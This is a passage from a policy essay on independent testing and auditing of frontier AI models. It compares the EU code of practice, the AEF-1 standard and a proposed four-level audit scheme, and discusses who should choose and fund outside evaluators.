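A safe harbour adds almost no security risk, because anyone can already use the model. Its main weakness is that uninvited researchers can't test a model before release, so users may encounter a flaw first. But flaws often survive from one version to the next, so the lab can use a report on today's model to decide what to test in the unreleased one. Some attackers will also claim to be researchers. The rules can't prevent that, but the lab can check afterwards whether their conversations met the safe harbour's conditions.

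### Agree on publication before testing starts

If outside testers need the lab's approval to speak, the public may learn nothing from them, however diverse, independent and well equipped they are. The lab and the testers should therefore agree in the contract, before either side knows the results, on what the testers can publish.

Getting outside views doesn't require disclosing hazardous details. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for openness about what an evaluation was for and how to interpret it. UK AISI summarises the approach as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", which means withholding details such as jailbreak methods and data on biological weapons.

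A deadline matters just as much. Under the EU's code, labs may not normally delay publication by evaluators who monitor models already on the market by more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. If the same limit applied before launch and the biosecurity specialist reported a flaw ten days before release, she could normally publish about a month after release. The lab would have six weeks to fix the problem, and its lawyers could no longer block publication by not replying.

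The code allows longer delays in exceptional cases, for example when publication would materially increase a serious risk. A cautious lab could make that claim about almost any jailbreak, so someone other than the lab should decide whether the exception applies. Brundage and colleagues propose a useful, broader penalty for secrecy. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do.

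### Three standards for outside testers

Several groups have tried to turn such ideas into general rules. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but following it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which organisations including METR, SecureBio and AVERI founded in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues propose a complete system of audits, with four assurance levels based on how much the auditor has checked first-hand.

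| | EU code of practice | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Requires independent evaluators | Pay must not depend on results, and evaluators disclose conflicts | Rules tighten with each level, and from the third level the audited company may not pay |
| Access | "Appropriate" access and information, usually for at least 20 business days | Enough to assess the features under test | From black-box queries to continuous access across the company |
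| Openness | Limits delays to publication for evaluators who monitor released models | Discloses who tested, the scope, and limits on access and publication | Full report for the board, with a summary for the public |

The code addresses security most directly in its definition of a qualified evaluator. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The sociologist would probably not have enough experience testing models. A lab can go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Such calls are a good idea because they reach people the lab doesn't know. But a lab could demand unusually long experience and then use the lack of qualified applicants as an excuse to avoid outside evaluation.

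Some important details of the code remain unsettled. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a July workshop on how independent and how qualified evaluators should be. The Commission chose participants for their experience evaluating models or their record of writing about AI governance. This is a sensible way to get informed advice, but people with those backgrounds may define a good evaluator as someone like themselves.

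AEF-1 focuses on the relationship between evaluator and lab. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says its staff contributed to the standard, which it describes as covering independence, access and transparency. Evaluators benefit from rules that give them more access, so their support for the standard isn't surprising. Still, the disclosures it requires would answer many of the questions that readers of a system card have. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* has its own list, which covers the system tested, its tools, the methods, the resources and the checks on the results. That list would help another scientist interpret a test, but it leaves out who paid for the test and who approved the report.

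Brundage and colleagues pay the most attention to the pool of auditors. They want it to be large and diverse, partly to support different methods, and they suggest training academics to enlarge it. They also say that loosely structured red-teaming is still essential for finding new problems. Yet their higher levels call for more and more credentials:

- **Level 1** takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. One small team can do it.
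- **Level 2** takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. It calls for accredited organisations.
- **Level 3** covers the whole company for several years, with more than one accredited auditor.
- **Level 4** aims to detect even deliberate deception, and may require security clearances.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all leading AI systems and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the top two impractical for now. Using several teams at the higher levels should reduce the chance that everyone misses the same thing, though it would help less if the teams all have the same accreditation and training.

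### Who will pick the new auditors?

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, so these questions will soon become more practical. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

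If the companies hire the auditors, they will presumably choose them too, which could repeat the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat. The timetable makes this worse, because six large companies looking for auditors in the same few weeks will probably turn to firms they already know. Minimum standards for internal controls are also not due until 31 January, a month after the auditors are due.

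An Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them from January 2028. But the word "commission" suggests that companies will choose their own auditors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legislation to require outside testing and put evaluators inside labs. An evaluator who works inside a lab can see far more than a visitor, and the lab can control what she takes home. She is also likely to make friends there. If the lab picks her, she may feel that she owes it her job. If the government picks her, it may require citizenship and a security clearance, and a technical specialist would be much more likely to be chosen than a sociologist.

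A law could let the lab nominate one evaluator for her technical skill and have an independent body with its own funding appoint another from an open call. The second evaluator could start by testing the model with its safeguards on, ask the first about whatever she couldn't test herself, and publish after a fixed delay, whether or not the lab liked the findings.
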